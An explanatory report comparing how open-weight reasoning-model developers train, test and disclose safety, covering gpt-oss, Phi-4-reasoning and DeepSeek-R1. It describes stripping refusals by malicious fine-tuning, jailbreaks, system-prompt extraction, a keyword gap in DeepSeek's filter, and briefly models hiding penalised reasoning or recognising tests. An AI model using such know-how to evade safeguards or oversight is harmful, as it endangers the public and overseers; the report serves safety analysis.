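# Why open reasoning-model developers invest unevenly in safety training and reporting

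## What counts as investing in the safety of a model anyone can download?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download. Weights, also called parameters, are the numbers learned in training that set how strongly the units of a neural network act on one another. Anyone who has them can run the model on their own machines, alter it and share it without asking the developer. People often call such models "open source", but Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that most developers don't release the training data or the training process. A closed model stays on its developer's servers. Users reach it through an app or through an API (application programming interface), which lets other software send requests to the model, usually for a fee.

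A reasoning model is a language model that writes out a long series of intermediate steps, its chain of thought, before it answers. This takes more computing per answer and helps most in mathematics, coding and science. OpenAI and Microsoft in the United States, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI in China, have all released reasoning models with open weights. What they publish about safety ranges from nothing to a long document with outside review. This may mean that some of these companies invest in safety and others don't, but what a company publishes is weak evidence of the work it has done, and some safety work loses much of its value once the weights are public.

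### How developers train a reasoning model, and where safety comes in

Training starts with an immense amount of text from across the internet. Developers clean the text and pretrain the model to predict it piece by piece, which teaches the model language and a broad stock of knowledge. This stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts. The resulting base model has this knowledge but no settled way of responding to requests.

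Safety work on an open model can begin with filtering its training data. In the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which accompanied its two open-weight reasoning models, OpenAI reports filtering the pretraining text for harmful content, above all hazardous biological knowledge. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) describe a filter that used less than 1% as much computing as training the model, though it also removed many harmless documents. They conclude from the research so far that filtering can keep a whole field of science out of a model but does much less for simple dispositions, such as a readiness to refuse.

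Those dispositions come mostly from the next stage, post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the base model further on chosen examples, typically requests paired with good answers. For safety, the developer uses refusal examples, which pair a harmful request with an answer that declines it or offers something safe.

The developer then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and the developer rewards some and penalises others. The reward can come from a program that compares the model's answer to a sum with the known answer, or runs the code it wrote. This kind of reinforcement learning accounts for much of a reasoning model's skill, but it measures only whether the answer is right. The reward can also come from people who judge the model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the ones they like. A developer who wants a safe model can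 have these judges mark down harmful answers. For gpt-oss, OpenAI used deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason through written safety rules before it responds.

A developer can train a model with checkable rewards without adding the safety examples or the safety preferences. Adding them is separate work with its own data and cost, so one company can do a lot of it and another very little while both produce models that are good at mathematics.

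Bengio and colleagues distinguish a model from the system built around it. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and content processing. Data filtering and safety training are model-level safeguards because they shape the model's weights. System-level safeguards, such as a filter that blocks harmful requests and answers, operate outside the model. OpenAI runs system-level safeguards on its own services but could not build them into gpt-oss. It told businesses that they might have to add their own, and for this reason it called its gpt-oss document a model card instead of a system card.

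Developers can also spend money on testing a model before release and on using the results to decide whether and how to release it. They can release it in stages, as the Chinese open-weight developer Z.ai did with GLM-5.3 in 2026. Vetted security partners examined the model first, wider access and an API followed, and the weights came last. Tse and colleagues offer this as an example for others in the *Framework*, which Z.ai wrote with the safety organisation Concordia AI, so this is the company's view of its own conduct.

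### Why public weights change the return on this work

On a closed service, the filter sits between the user and the model, so a user has to fool it. Someone who runs the weights on their own hardware can leave the filter out, so it does nothing against anyone with a bit of determination. Tse and colleagues still see some use in releasing a filter with the weights, because it helps against accidents and unsophisticated misuse and gives businesses a starting point for their own protections.

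A downloaded model keeps its safety training, but fine-tuning can undo it. Companies use fine-tuning to adapt a model to their own documents, and someone else can use the same procedure to remove its refusals with a small number of harmful examples. Researchers have tried to build models that resist this, but Casper and colleagues report that when outside teams attacked these models, the best withstood only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can also weaken safety training, even when no one intends it.

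How high a barrier this leaves depends on the model. Casper and colleagues note that even thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Tse and colleagues argue that the barrier is higher for the largest open-weight models, which need a lot of computing power just to run. These claims can both be true because models vary so much in size. The smaller gpt-oss model fits on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory, while Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. But only one capable person has to alter a model and upload the copy for everyone else to download it. Thousands of text models with deliberately disabled safeguards already exist.

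Developers also can't take back an open-weight release. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's closed model GPT-4o excessively flattering, and outside testers found that it encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It can't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. Developers can't see who is using an open-weight model on other people's machines, or for what.

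Most people who download a model never alter it, and for them its safety training works as well as it would on a closed service. Filtering hazardous text out of the training data holds up better under attack than safety training does, because fine-tuning then has to teach the model the missing knowledge instead of uncovering it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites an experiment in which filtering out text on biological hazards made a model more than ten times as resistant to learning that material through fine-tuning as the usual post-training defences did. But a model that never learned the material can still work with it if a user pastes in a textbook chapter. The developer's spending therefore buys fairly good protection against careless and casual misuse, and much weaker protection against a skilled attacker. The same spending would buy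 more protection on a closed service, where the developer can also filter and monitor use and cut off accounts.

### Doing, reporting and behaving

"Safety investment" can mean the safety work a developer does, what it publishes about that work, or how the finished model behaves. These match less often than one might expect, and outsiders can observe only the last two.

A developer may do safety work without reporting it. Bengio and colleagues find that the public knows little about how most advanced models are safeguarded, though they accept that some of this secrecy protects legitimate trade secrets. Even developers that describe their safety work leave gaps. Casper and colleagues had trouble comparing data filters because model cards often omit how much text the developer removed and how much computing the filtering took. They also knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss,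 whose developer had reported pre-release tests of what happens when an attacker fine-tunes the weights. Some other developers may have run such tests privately. An empty safety section therefore does not prove that the developer did no safety work, but outsiders have no reason to assume it did any.

A developer can also do safety work and report it without much changing the model's behaviour. OpenAI reported its filter on hazardous biological text for gpt-oss, but Casper and colleagues, summarizing research by Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI, describe the filtering as ineffective.

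Behaviour seems to be the strongest of the three kinds of evidence, but it has to be interpreted carefully. Testing a company's chatbot means testing a whole system, including its filters, and the downloaded weights may respond quite differently to the same request. Bengio and colleagues warn that models have become better at distinguishing tests from ordinary use. Behaviour also gives little evidence of its cause. A model might refuse a request because its developer trained it to, or because it was trained to imitate the answers of another company's model (a technique called distillation) and picked up its refusals.

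The workable way to compare companies is by what they publish about their safety work, checked against independent tests of their models' behaviour where these exist. By this measure, a company invests lightly if it publishes little or nothing about safety training and testing, and heavily if it documents its training, tests for dangerous capabilities and review by outsiders. The measure is flawed because it underrates companies that do substantial safety work but don't publish it.

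### Two kinds of safety test

The tests developers publish measure two different things. A content-safety test checks whether the model gives harmful, biased or illegal answers. Testers send the model requests it should refuse, such as for hateful material or criminal advice, and count how often the response is acceptable. A harder version puts the same requests inside a jailbreak, a prompt written to get past the safety training.

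A dangerous-capability test measures the most a model could do to help someone cause severe harm. OpenAI tested gpt-oss on finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, answering questions about failed virology experiments and solving hacking exercises. It compared some of the biology scores with those of human experts.

A refusal is usually the right answer in the content-safety test, but it spoils the measurement in the capability test, because a model that declines to answer scores low however much it knows. Testers therefore try to prevent refusals when they measure capability. OpenAI used jailbreak prompts on the DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi models it tested for comparison, and it fine-tuned a copy of its own model for harmful use, as an attacker might.

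A model can do well on a content-safety test and badly on a capability test, or the reverse. A model that refuses every question about pathogens may still have a lot of dangerous knowledge, while a weak model with no safety training may have none. Refusals matter a lot in closed models because the developer can protect them. Attackers can remove them from open-weight models, so the capability test is a better measure of the worst case, while the content-safety test measures what ordinary users will encounter. A developer that publishes only content-safety scores has not publicly examined the worst case.

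### The five developers and how they earn their money

OpenAI sells subscriptions to ChatGPT and API access to its closed models, and gives gpt-oss away under a permissive licence.

Microsoft makes its money from software and cloud computing, and its cloud business also gives it an interest in other developers' open models. In September 2026, the Chinese business publication 钛媒体 reported that Microsoft, Google and Amazon were negotiating over paying Moonshot for Kimi (*微软、谷歌、亚马逊三大云巨头，现在要给Kimi交模型税了！*).

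According to reporting by The Information, relayed in 张's *报道：DeepSeek年化营收突破10亿美元，计划在10月底前完成第二轮融资*, DeepSeek's annualized revenue passed $1 billion in September 2026. Almost all of its revenue comes from API fees, while its popular chatbot is free and has no ads.

Alibaba, whose Qwen team builds its models, is mainly an online retailer with a large cloud business. In the quarter to September 2026, the unit that contains Qwen brought in 4.4 billion of the group's 271.5 billion yuan in revenue and lost 10.5 billion yuan, according to *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (饶, 2026).

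Moonshot AI, a start-up of about 300 people that makes the Kimi models, gets more than 70% of its revenue from its API, according to 李 (2026) in *在K3爆火之际，来聊聊Kimi的商业化前景*. It also requires large commercial users of Kimi K3 to buy a licence, according to ChinaTechNews' *China's AI firms are winning global attention but not the profit race* (2026).

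## What do OpenAI and Microsoft publish about their open reasoning models?

OpenAI and Microsoft released open reasoning models in 2025, and neither company depends on them for income. Each published a long document alongside the weights. More than half of OpenAI's model card covers safety, compared with about one page of Microsoft's technical report.

### What OpenAI did to gpt-oss before release

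OpenAI screened harmful material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats out of gpt-oss's pretraining text, reusing a filter it had built for GPT-4o. It also roughly halved the amount of text it took from several biology datasets, according to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's own study of what an attacker could do with gpt-oss.

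They then checked whether the halving had mattered by comparing gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model that is about as capable in general. Since o4-mini had gone through no such reduction, one would expect it to know more biology. The team trained both models to stop refusing and gave them the same biology tests, and the two scored about the same. The models differ in other ways, so this isn't a clean experiment, but it gives little reason to think the reduction removed much knowledge. Wallace and colleagues also find the result reassuring in one way, because it suggests an attacker might not gain much by training the missing text back in.

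OpenAI afterwards trained gpt-oss to refuse harmful requests, resist jailbreaks, and follow an order of authority among instructions. Whoever hosts the model can write a system message, a business that builds an app on it can write a developer message, and the user writes last. OpenAI collected examples in which these messages conflict and trained the model to obey the system message over the developer's, and the developer's over the user's. A company that runs gpt-oss can then forbid something in its own message, and users shouldn't be able to overrule it.

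OpenAI deliberately put no direct training pressure on gpt-oss's chain of thought, because its earlier research had found that a model penalised for "bad thoughts" can learn to hide them and misbehave anyway. Developers can therefore monitor the reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. But the reasoning may contain invented facts and language that breaks OpenAI's content rules, so the company tells developers not to show it to users unfiltered.

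### How gpt-oss scored on content safety

OpenAI's main content-safety score is the share of responses that a grading model did not classify as unsafe, so 1.000 is perfect. On the older of its two test sets, gpt-oss-120b scored between 0.967 and 1.000 in every category. OpenAI concedes that its recent models do so well on this set that the results are no longer very informative.

The newer set, called Production Benchmarks, uses longer conversations that resemble real use. gpt-oss-120b scored 0.967 for sexual content involving minors and 0.950 for conversations about the intent to self-harm, but 0.817 for violent wrongdoing and 0.692 for non-violent wrongdoing. The grading model judged about three in ten responses in that last category unsafe. The closed o4-mini scored slightly lower there, at 0.658, and lower in most other categories, but higher on violent wrongdoing, at 0.845. OpenAI mentions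 this shortfall only for the smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, although gpt-oss-120b also scored below o4-mini.

When OpenAI wrapped harmful requests in known jailbreaks, gpt-oss-120b scored between 0.979 and 0.993, about level with o4-mini. It did clearly worse than o4-mini at putting the system message ahead of users' requests. When users tried to extract a confidential system message, it scored 0.832 against o4-mini's 0.993. When they tried to make it output a forbidden phrase, it scored 0.780 against 0.917, and gpt-oss-20b scored 0.639. OpenAI doesn't know why. The weakness matters more in an open model than in a closed one, because a small business that downloads gpt-oss may have little besides the system message to control it with.

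OpenAI also reports that gpt-oss-120b gave wrong answers to 49% of a set of questions about people, compared with 36% for o4-mini. The company expected this because smaller models know less. Publishing unfavorable results like this one makes OpenAI's favorable results easier to believe. Where gpt-oss-120b matches o4-mini, the comparison covers only the models themselves, not the system-level safeguards on OpenAI's own services.

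### What a determined attacker could make of the model

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework contains its rules for severe risks and tracks three categories of capability: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement. A model rated High in a category would significantly increase the risk from existing routes to severe harm. In biology, for example, it would give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The framework commits OpenAI to adequate safeguards for such a model. OpenAI had already treated ChatGPT Agent, a closed system, as High in biology. It can't put the same safeguards around downloaded weights, so a High rating for gpt-oss would have been hard to reconcile with an open release.

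The unaltered gpt-oss-120b did not reach OpenAI's indicative thresholds for High in any category. For self-improvement, OpenAI tested whether the model could fix real software bugs, reproduce code changes made by OpenAI staff and replicate published AI research. OpenAI's closed models o3 and o4-mini did best on all these tests. The company did no further testing in this category because it judged gpt-oss to be far from High and thought more fine-tuning was unlikely to change that.

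OpenAI also simulated malicious fine-tuning for biology and cyber. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical skill, good infrastructure, specialised data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not train a model like gpt-oss from scratch. OpenAI took the attacker's role using its own reinforcement learning tools. It made one version of gpt-oss-120b that only had its refusals removed, and others with extra training in biology or hacking. It has released none of them. Removing the refusals was easy. The refusal rate on unsafe requests fell to nearly zero, and that version kept its scores on general benchmarks.

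The effect is clearest in a test of long-form questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released model scored zero because it always refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version beat the human expert baseline of about 20%. A developer that published only the released model's score would have made the model look safe on this test.

The fine-tuned model did less well on practical laboratory problems. In one test, ProtocolQA, a model is given a published laboratory procedure with a serious error added, along with a description of the failed result, and has to say how to fix it. OpenAI gave the same questions to 19 scientists with doctorates, and every model it tested, including the fine-tuned gpt-oss, scored below their median of 42%. OpenAI also wrote a test based on 52 procedures that experts had used themselves and that can't be found online. All the models fell short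 of its 36.4% threshold, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. On multiple-choice questions about tacit knowledge, which people in a field rarely write down, all the models beat the 80th-percentile expert score of 63%, but none reached the experts' consensus score of 80%.

Extra training for hacking made little difference. OpenAI used capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a system or program to find a hidden piece of text. On the professional-level exercises, the fine-tuned model's improvement was within the margin of error, and it scored three percentage points below o3. In five simulated computer networks, no model completed an attack without hints. One reason is that the original gpt-oss never refused these exercises, so there were no refusals for the training to remove. Most failures also had little to do with hacking skill, as the model managed its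 time badly or gave up on promising approaches too soon. Wallace and colleagues estimate that it would need 367 attempts per exercise to solve three quarters of the professional ones. That many attempts might be practical against a copy of some software but would probably attract attention on a live system.

Wallace and colleagues compared fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3, which OpenAI had rated below High, and with three open models that an attacker could already download: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking and Moonshot's Kimi K2. Fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on tacit knowledge and did worse on the other internal biology tests. It was generally more capable than the open models, though often not by much. It was about equal to Kimi K2 on tacit knowledge and slightly ahead of DeepSeek on ProtocolQA, and its differences from all three on the long-form questions were within the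 noise. Its lead was statistically significant only on the new troubleshooting test. The researchers conclude that gpt-oss may add a little to the biological capability of open models but doesn't substantially advance it.

In this comparison, OpenAI fine-tuned only its own model and gave the other models no equivalent tools, so an attacker could probably get more out of DeepSeek, Qwen or Kimi than these scores suggest. That strengthens the claim that gpt-oss adds little to what was already available, but the comparison doesn't measure the worst case for the other three models.

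The study's "worst-case" label is also too strong. Its training sets were fairly small, its tools were simple, and most of its tests are harmless stand-ins for the real tasks. Wallace and colleagues accept that more elaborate tools, or more pretraining on the filtered text, might have raised the scores. The results are better read as what one very well-equipped team achieved than as an upper limit on what anyone could achieve.

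### How the results entered the release decision

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal body, reviewed the tests and concluded that even the fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b did not reach the High level in biology or cyber. OpenAI, which had postponed the release for more safety testing, then published the weights. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace and colleagues state that their findings contributed to this decision. In a later abstract for the ICLR machine-learning conference, they replaced that statement with one that the results led them to believe the net new harm from the release is limited. The findings are otherwise the same, so the change probably matters little.

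OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek's R1-0528. At that stage, SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran its own tests and found the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally ahead of DeepSeek. Alibaba then released Qwen3 Thinking, and Moonshot released Kimi K2. OpenAI added both models to its comparison and found that they had roughly caught up, so gpt-oss no longer advanced the state of the art by much. The awkward consequence is that the case for releasing gpt-oss became stronger because competitors had released capable models.

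If every developer reasons this way, each release can look harmless compared with the one before while open models as a group become steadily more dangerous. Wallace and colleagues raise this problem and argue that developers should consider absolute risk as well. OpenAI did this by checking gpt-oss against its High threshold. The check is only reliable if the threshold is sound, and the threshold was the main thing outside reviewers couldn't examine.

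### What METR reviewed, and what it didn't

OpenAI asked three outside parties to review its fine-tuning method: SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities. The reviewers saw an early draft of the study, descriptions of the training data, and results from an earlier trial of the method on o4-mini. They also had an hour to question the research team. They made 22 recommendations in total. OpenAI reports acting on 11, including 9 of the 12 that reviewers had marked as highly urgent.

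In its own account of the review, METR says it made 17 recommendations, 6 of them highly urgent. OpenAI had limited the review in advance to changes that were relevant to catastrophic risk and could be made within 14 business days. These were mostly better ways to draw out dangerous capabilities and additional tests. METR counts five of its six urgent requests as met. OpenAI corrected a version of ProtocolQA that had overestimated the models' performance and retested all the models. It also added training material closer to that test, stated its assumptions about the attacker, showed how results changed with more attempts, and separated refusals from real failures. METR writes that OpenAI reported adopting 9 of the 17 recommendations, but the figures in METR's summary add up to 8.

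METR considers the sixth urgent request, which asked for clear criteria for rating a model High, only partly met. METR explains that o3, a model close to the threshold, had beaten the expert baselines in three of four biology tests, so a lot seemed to depend on the fourth, ProtocolQA. OpenAI replied that it decides through a holistic process, and later that it has "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. It didn't disclose the thresholds or how it had set and registered them. An outsider can check that gpt-oss scored below the experts on ProtocolQA, but not whether a higher score would have stopped the release.

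Even the expert baseline for ProtocolQA is a little unclear. In the model card, OpenAI describes 54% as the experts' consensus score, while Wallace and colleagues describe it as the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. The discrepancy doesn't affect the result for gpt-oss, because every model also fell below the lower median score, but it could matter for a more capable model.

METR did not assess gpt-oss's overall capabilities or whether OpenAI should release the weights. Its review covered biology and cyber but not self-improvement. It didn't consider what might happen if someone with more resources than the attacker OpenAI imagined improved the model, for example a biotechnology start-up that retrained it heavily for legitimate purposes and then published the result. OpenAI had not asked METR to judge whether the thresholds were valid.

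The review took place under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve METR's account before publication. METR says its conclusions didn't change, but at OpenAI's request it removed a passage comparing how the published study and an earlier draft treated the thresholds. OpenAI's control over the account limited METR's independence, though METR still openly criticized OpenAI on the thresholds. OpenAI received a serious outside check of its method, but not an outside judgment of the release.

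### Microsoft's page on Phi-4-reasoning

Microsoft released Phi-4-reasoning and a variant, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, in April 2025, about three months before gpt-oss. Both Phi models have 14 billion parameters. *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (Abdin, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) has about 530 words on safety evaluation and a paragraph elsewhere on the safety data.

Microsoft's team collected varied safety-related requests and had OpenAI's o3-mini answer them, as it had for the mathematics and coding problems. They added written guidelines to the safety requests so that the answers would follow Microsoft's standards for responsible AI. They then deleted the guidelines and trained Phi on the bare requests and answers, hoping it would learn to behave as if the guidelines were still there. Some of Phi's good behaviour may therefore come from an OpenAI model. As a side effect, Phi tends to recite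 versions of the guidelines in its chain of thought, which anyone running an open-weight model can read. Abdin and colleagues call the effect of this on safety an open research topic.

Safety also somewhat influenced the other choices Microsoft's researchers made. They could build on either of two versions of the older Phi-4 that did about equally well on reasoning, and they chose the one that scored slightly better on safety. But they used a mathematics test and a science test to guide their training experiments, and safety data appears only in the last of the twelve experiments they describe. The reinforcement learning that turned Phi-4-reasoning into Phi-4-reasoning-plus used only mathematics problems. It rewarded correct answers and penalised repetition, bad formatting and unsuitable length, with no reward for safe behaviour.

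Abdin and colleagues report two safety tests. In the first, one language model plays a user and talks to Phi, while another judges how often Phi is jailbroken, produces potentially harmful content or leaks copyrighted and other protected material. Their one-sentence summary of the results says that Phi-4-reasoning shows "minor regression" compared with Phi-4. They don't give a figure, so readers can't tell how safe Phi-4 was or how much worse the new model is. The summary also doesn't mention the plus variant, which went through the additional training without safety rewards.

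The lack of a figure stands out because the same team is careful about its capability scores. To compare models on AIME 2025, 30 problems from a mathematics competition for American school students, it ran each model 50 times and plotted the spread of scores. It also criticises other developers for relying on single runs.

Microsoft does report numbers for the second test, Toxigen, in which the model has to tell toxic statements about 13 groups of people from neutral ones. Phi-4-reasoning correctly classified 86.7% of the toxic statements, up from 72.6% for the older Phi-4, but its accuracy on neutral statements was lower, at 84.7% compared with 90.0%. These results are useful for anyone who wants to moderate a forum with Phi, but a model that recognises hateful language may still write it on request.

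Abdin and colleagues acknowledge some of these limits. They warn that automated judges handle long chains of thought poorly, because a model may harmlessly repeat a dangerous question or explore a hypothetical case. They also acknowledge the need for tests in ordinary, harmless conversations. The report includes no dangerous-capability tests, simulation of malicious fine-tuning or outside review, and no reason for omitting them.

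### Did reporting grow with later models?

Microsoft also released a retrained version of DeepSeek-R1 in April 2025. In March 2026, it added Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B, which can also interpret images, to its own line of open reasoning models. *Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B Technical Report* (Aneja, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) covers the model's safety in about 230 words, less than half the space its predecessor got, but includes more useful information. It names four public datasets used in the safety training, which include examples of hateful images, harmful requests and attempts at manipulation. It also reports that automated attacks on the model produced a "defect rate" of 1.4% for text requests and 4.5% for requests with images.

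Those two numbers are hard to interpret. They are presumably the share of responses that broke Microsoft's content rules, but Aneja and colleagues don't say how many requests they made or how hard those were, and they give no rate for any other model. They also tested for jailbreaks, copyright problems and invented information but didn't report separate scores. A business can at least see from the threefold difference between text and images where the model is weaker. The main text again has no dangerous-capability tests. Microsoft's reporting became shorter and more concrete between 2025 and 2026, but it still covered only content safety.

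OpenAI seems to have released no general-purpose successor to gpt-oss by late 2026, though this is hard to confirm. The newest releases it lists, from September to early November 2026, are GPT-6 models and an image generator, none of which it presents as open-weight. In August 2026 the company was still using gpt-oss-120b to demonstrate the speed of its new chip, according to OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference*. It is therefore unknown whether OpenAI would do as much for a second open model.

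A second release would also be a harder test of OpenAI's policy. The company compared gpt-oss with o3, which is now far behind the frontier. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) places its closed model Astra at Critical for cybersecurity, the level above High. This means that, with the right tools, Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. An open model could now trail the best closed models by a wide margin and still be much more capable than o3. The reassuring findings about gpt-oss apply only to that model, compared with its rivals in mid-2025.

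### Can size or capability explain the gap?

OpenAI published a worst-case study with outside review, while Microsoft published a page on content safety. Both companies are American and sell closed products, so nationality alone can't explain the difference. A more charitable explanation is that Microsoft's models are too small and weak to need the same scrutiny. The companies' own results on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and Codeforces, a rating from programming contests, allow a rough check.

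| Model | Parameters (billions) | GPQA Diamond (%) | AIME 2025 (%) | Codeforces rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 14 | 67.1 | 63.1 | 1736 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 14 | 69.3 | 78.0 | 1723 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 20.9 | 71.5 | 91.7 | 2230 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 116.8 | 80.1 | 92.5 | 2463 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 | 73.0 | 70.4 | 2029 |

Abdin and colleagues reported the figures for Phi and DeepSeek-R1. OpenAI reported those for gpt-oss, using the models' highest reasoning setting and no tools. The two teams used different testing methods, so small differences between their figures mean little.

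Capability explains part of the gap. The larger gpt-oss model scores well above Phi on all three tests, and OpenAI fine-tuned only that one for its worst-case study. It could reasonably assume that if the larger model stayed below High, the smaller one would too. Phi also seems weakest in the areas a biological attacker would need most. Abdin and colleagues found that reasoning training helped less in biology and chemistry than in physics and mathematics, and that their models struggled to recall facts without a document to consult. An expensive fine-tuning study of a 14-billion-parameter model that recalls facts poorly might well have found nothing alarming.

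But Microsoft didn't make this argument in its report, and it isn't obvious enough to leave unstated. Phi-4-reasoning-plus outscored the original DeepSeek-R1 on AIME 2025 and came within four points of it on GPQA Diamond. OpenAI first chose a later version of R1 as the open model to compare with its own in biology. Phi may still have been much less dangerous than R1, since neither benchmark measures how much a model could help with an attack. Even a modest set of biology questions, without any fine-tuning, would have provided some evidence either way.

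Size explains the difference in content-safety reporting even less well. The smaller gpt-oss model is not much bigger than Phi, and OpenAI published its scores for every category of harmful content, including those where the model did badly. Microsoft ran an automated test on Phi-4-reasoning but did not report the results. A year later it published defect rates for a 15-billion-parameter model, so such figures can be produced for small models. Small models also run on ordinary hardware, so their everyday behaviour matters to more people.

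The documents' different purposes probably explain some of the remaining difference. Microsoft's researchers were writing about how to get strong reasoning out of a small model. Aneja and colleagues (2026) describe their goal as giving practical insight to the research community, and they refer readers to a separate model card for advice on safe use. OpenAI was documenting a product release under a standing company policy that required it to look for severe risks. Both companies have made voluntary safety commitments, but OpenAI had a specific internal procedure, with named risk categories and a committee that had to review the results before the weights were released.

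## What do DeepSeek's reports say about safety?

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, three months before Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning. Microsoft and OpenAI later compared their own open models with it. DeepSeek posted a preprint with the model and published a peer-reviewed version in *Nature* that September. For V4, a much larger model released in April 2026, it published a technical report and a separate model card. The R1 preprint has a few sentences on safety, the *Nature* version has about eleven pages, and the V4 model card has no safety results.

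### A few sentences in the R1 preprint

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes four stages of training, with safety introduced in the fourth. DeepSeek first fine-tuned a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, on thousands of long worked examples. It then applied reinforcement learning to problems with checkable answers, such as those in mathematics and coding. Next, it had the model produce about 600,000 correct reasoning examples, added about 200,000 others on writing, factual questions and similar tasks, and fine-tuned the base model on the whole set. Finally, it ran reinforcement learning again on a wider range of requests, with rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness as well as correct answers.

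The R1 report explains the harmlessness reward in one sentence. A reward model, a separate model trained to score responses as people would, checked R1's whole response for risks, biases and harmful content. That included the chain of thought, which OpenAI deliberately left alone when it trained gpt-oss. Guo and colleagues didn't test whether the reward had taught R1 to hide bad reasoning.

DeepSeek's researchers mention safety again when they explain a disappointing score. On Chinese SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, R1 got 63.7% right, while DeepSeek's non-reasoning model V3 got 68.0%. On the English version, R1 did better than V3. The researchers say R1 scored lower in Chinese because it refused some questions after "safety RL" (reinforcement learning for safety), and they estimate that it would have scored over 70% without that training. This drop in accuracy is the only effect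 of safety training that they measured. They don't say which questions R1 refused. Short factual questions seem unlikely to be harmful requests, so the training may also have taught R1 to avoid certain subjects.

Guo and colleagues say little else about safety. They mention in the introduction that post-training can align models with "social values". None of the 20 benchmarks in their main results table is a safety test. The limitations they list are weaker role-play and tool use, mixed languages, sensitivity to prompt wording, and slow progress on software engineering.

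DeepSeek also released the weights of seven models that never went through the harmlessness stage. One was R1-Zero, an experiment in which the team rewarded the base model only for correct answers and the right format. The other six were small models that the team made by fine-tuning Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama on R1's 800,000 examples. The team used no reinforcement learning on these six because it only wanted to show that distillation works. They may have learned some refusals from the examples or kept some from earlier training, but the preprint includes no test of either. The smallest of the six are also the versions that an ordinary computer can run.

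### What peer review added

*Nature* published the revised paper on 17 September 2025. R1 is thought to be the first major language model to go through peer review, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, a reprint of *Nature*'s own news story. In response to reviewers' comments, DeepSeek's team toned down humanlike descriptions of the model and added details about its training data and safety. Reviewer Lewis Tunstall, of the model-sharing company Hugging Face, told the reporter that it is very hard to judge whether such systems are risky unless developers share much of this process publicly.

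The main addition on safety in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025) is a report in its supplement. The supplement also gives some details of the training. DeepSeek used 12,000 questions to train R1 for harmlessness, compared with roughly 80,000 problems in mathematics, code, science and logic. DeepSeek trained the harmlessness reward model on sets of responses ranked from better to worse.

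DeepSeek may have run safety tests before reviewers asked for them and never published the results. The company says it built its in-house test to monitor the safety of its models. But it collected some of its comparison scores in April 2025, three months after releasing R1, so those scores can't have informed the decision to publish the weights. The reviewers could influence only what DeepSeek disclosed, because the model was already public. By the time the paper came out, R1 had been downloaded 10.9 million times from Hugging Face. By contrast, METR and SecureBio commented on OpenAI's tests before gpt-oss was released.

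### The filter around DeepSeek's own service

The safety report begins with DeepSeek's "risk control system", a system-level safeguard on its official services. After each exchange, the system compares the user's message with a list of keywords that often appear in risky conversations. If a keyword matches, the system sends the message and R1's response to DeepSeek-V3, with instructions to check the response against 11 safety standards and list the numbers of any it breaks. The system then uses V3's answer to decide whether to retract the exchange.

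Some of the standards are ones any AI company might have, such as those forbidding hate, encouragement of self-harm, advice on fraud or hacking, and help with making weapons or drugs. Others forbid R1 from promising services it can't perform, predicting stock market crashes within the next six months, or teaching users how to get around network restrictions. One requires it to comply with local laws and policies. No standard deals specifically with biological or chemical attacks, though "controlled biochemicals" appear in a list of dangerous items under illegal activities.

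The keyword list presumably saves computation, because V3 has to review only the conversations that match it. But V3 never reviews a harmful request that contains none of the listed words.

People who download R1 don't get this system. DeepSeek recommends that businesses build something similar and publishes the full instructions it gives V3. V3 is also an open-weight model, so a company could reproduce a good part of the filter. But it would have to write its own keyword list and either run a second model with 671 billion parameters or find a smaller substitute.

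### How R1 answered 1,120 risky questions

DeepSeek sorted the risks of harmful content into four groups: discrimination, illegal behaviour, harmful behaviour and ethical problems. It divided these into 28 subcategories, including cybercrime, gambling, threats to national security, privacy violations and marriage ethics. Its staff wrote 20 questions in Chinese for each subcategory and translated them into English, making 1,120 questions across the two languages.

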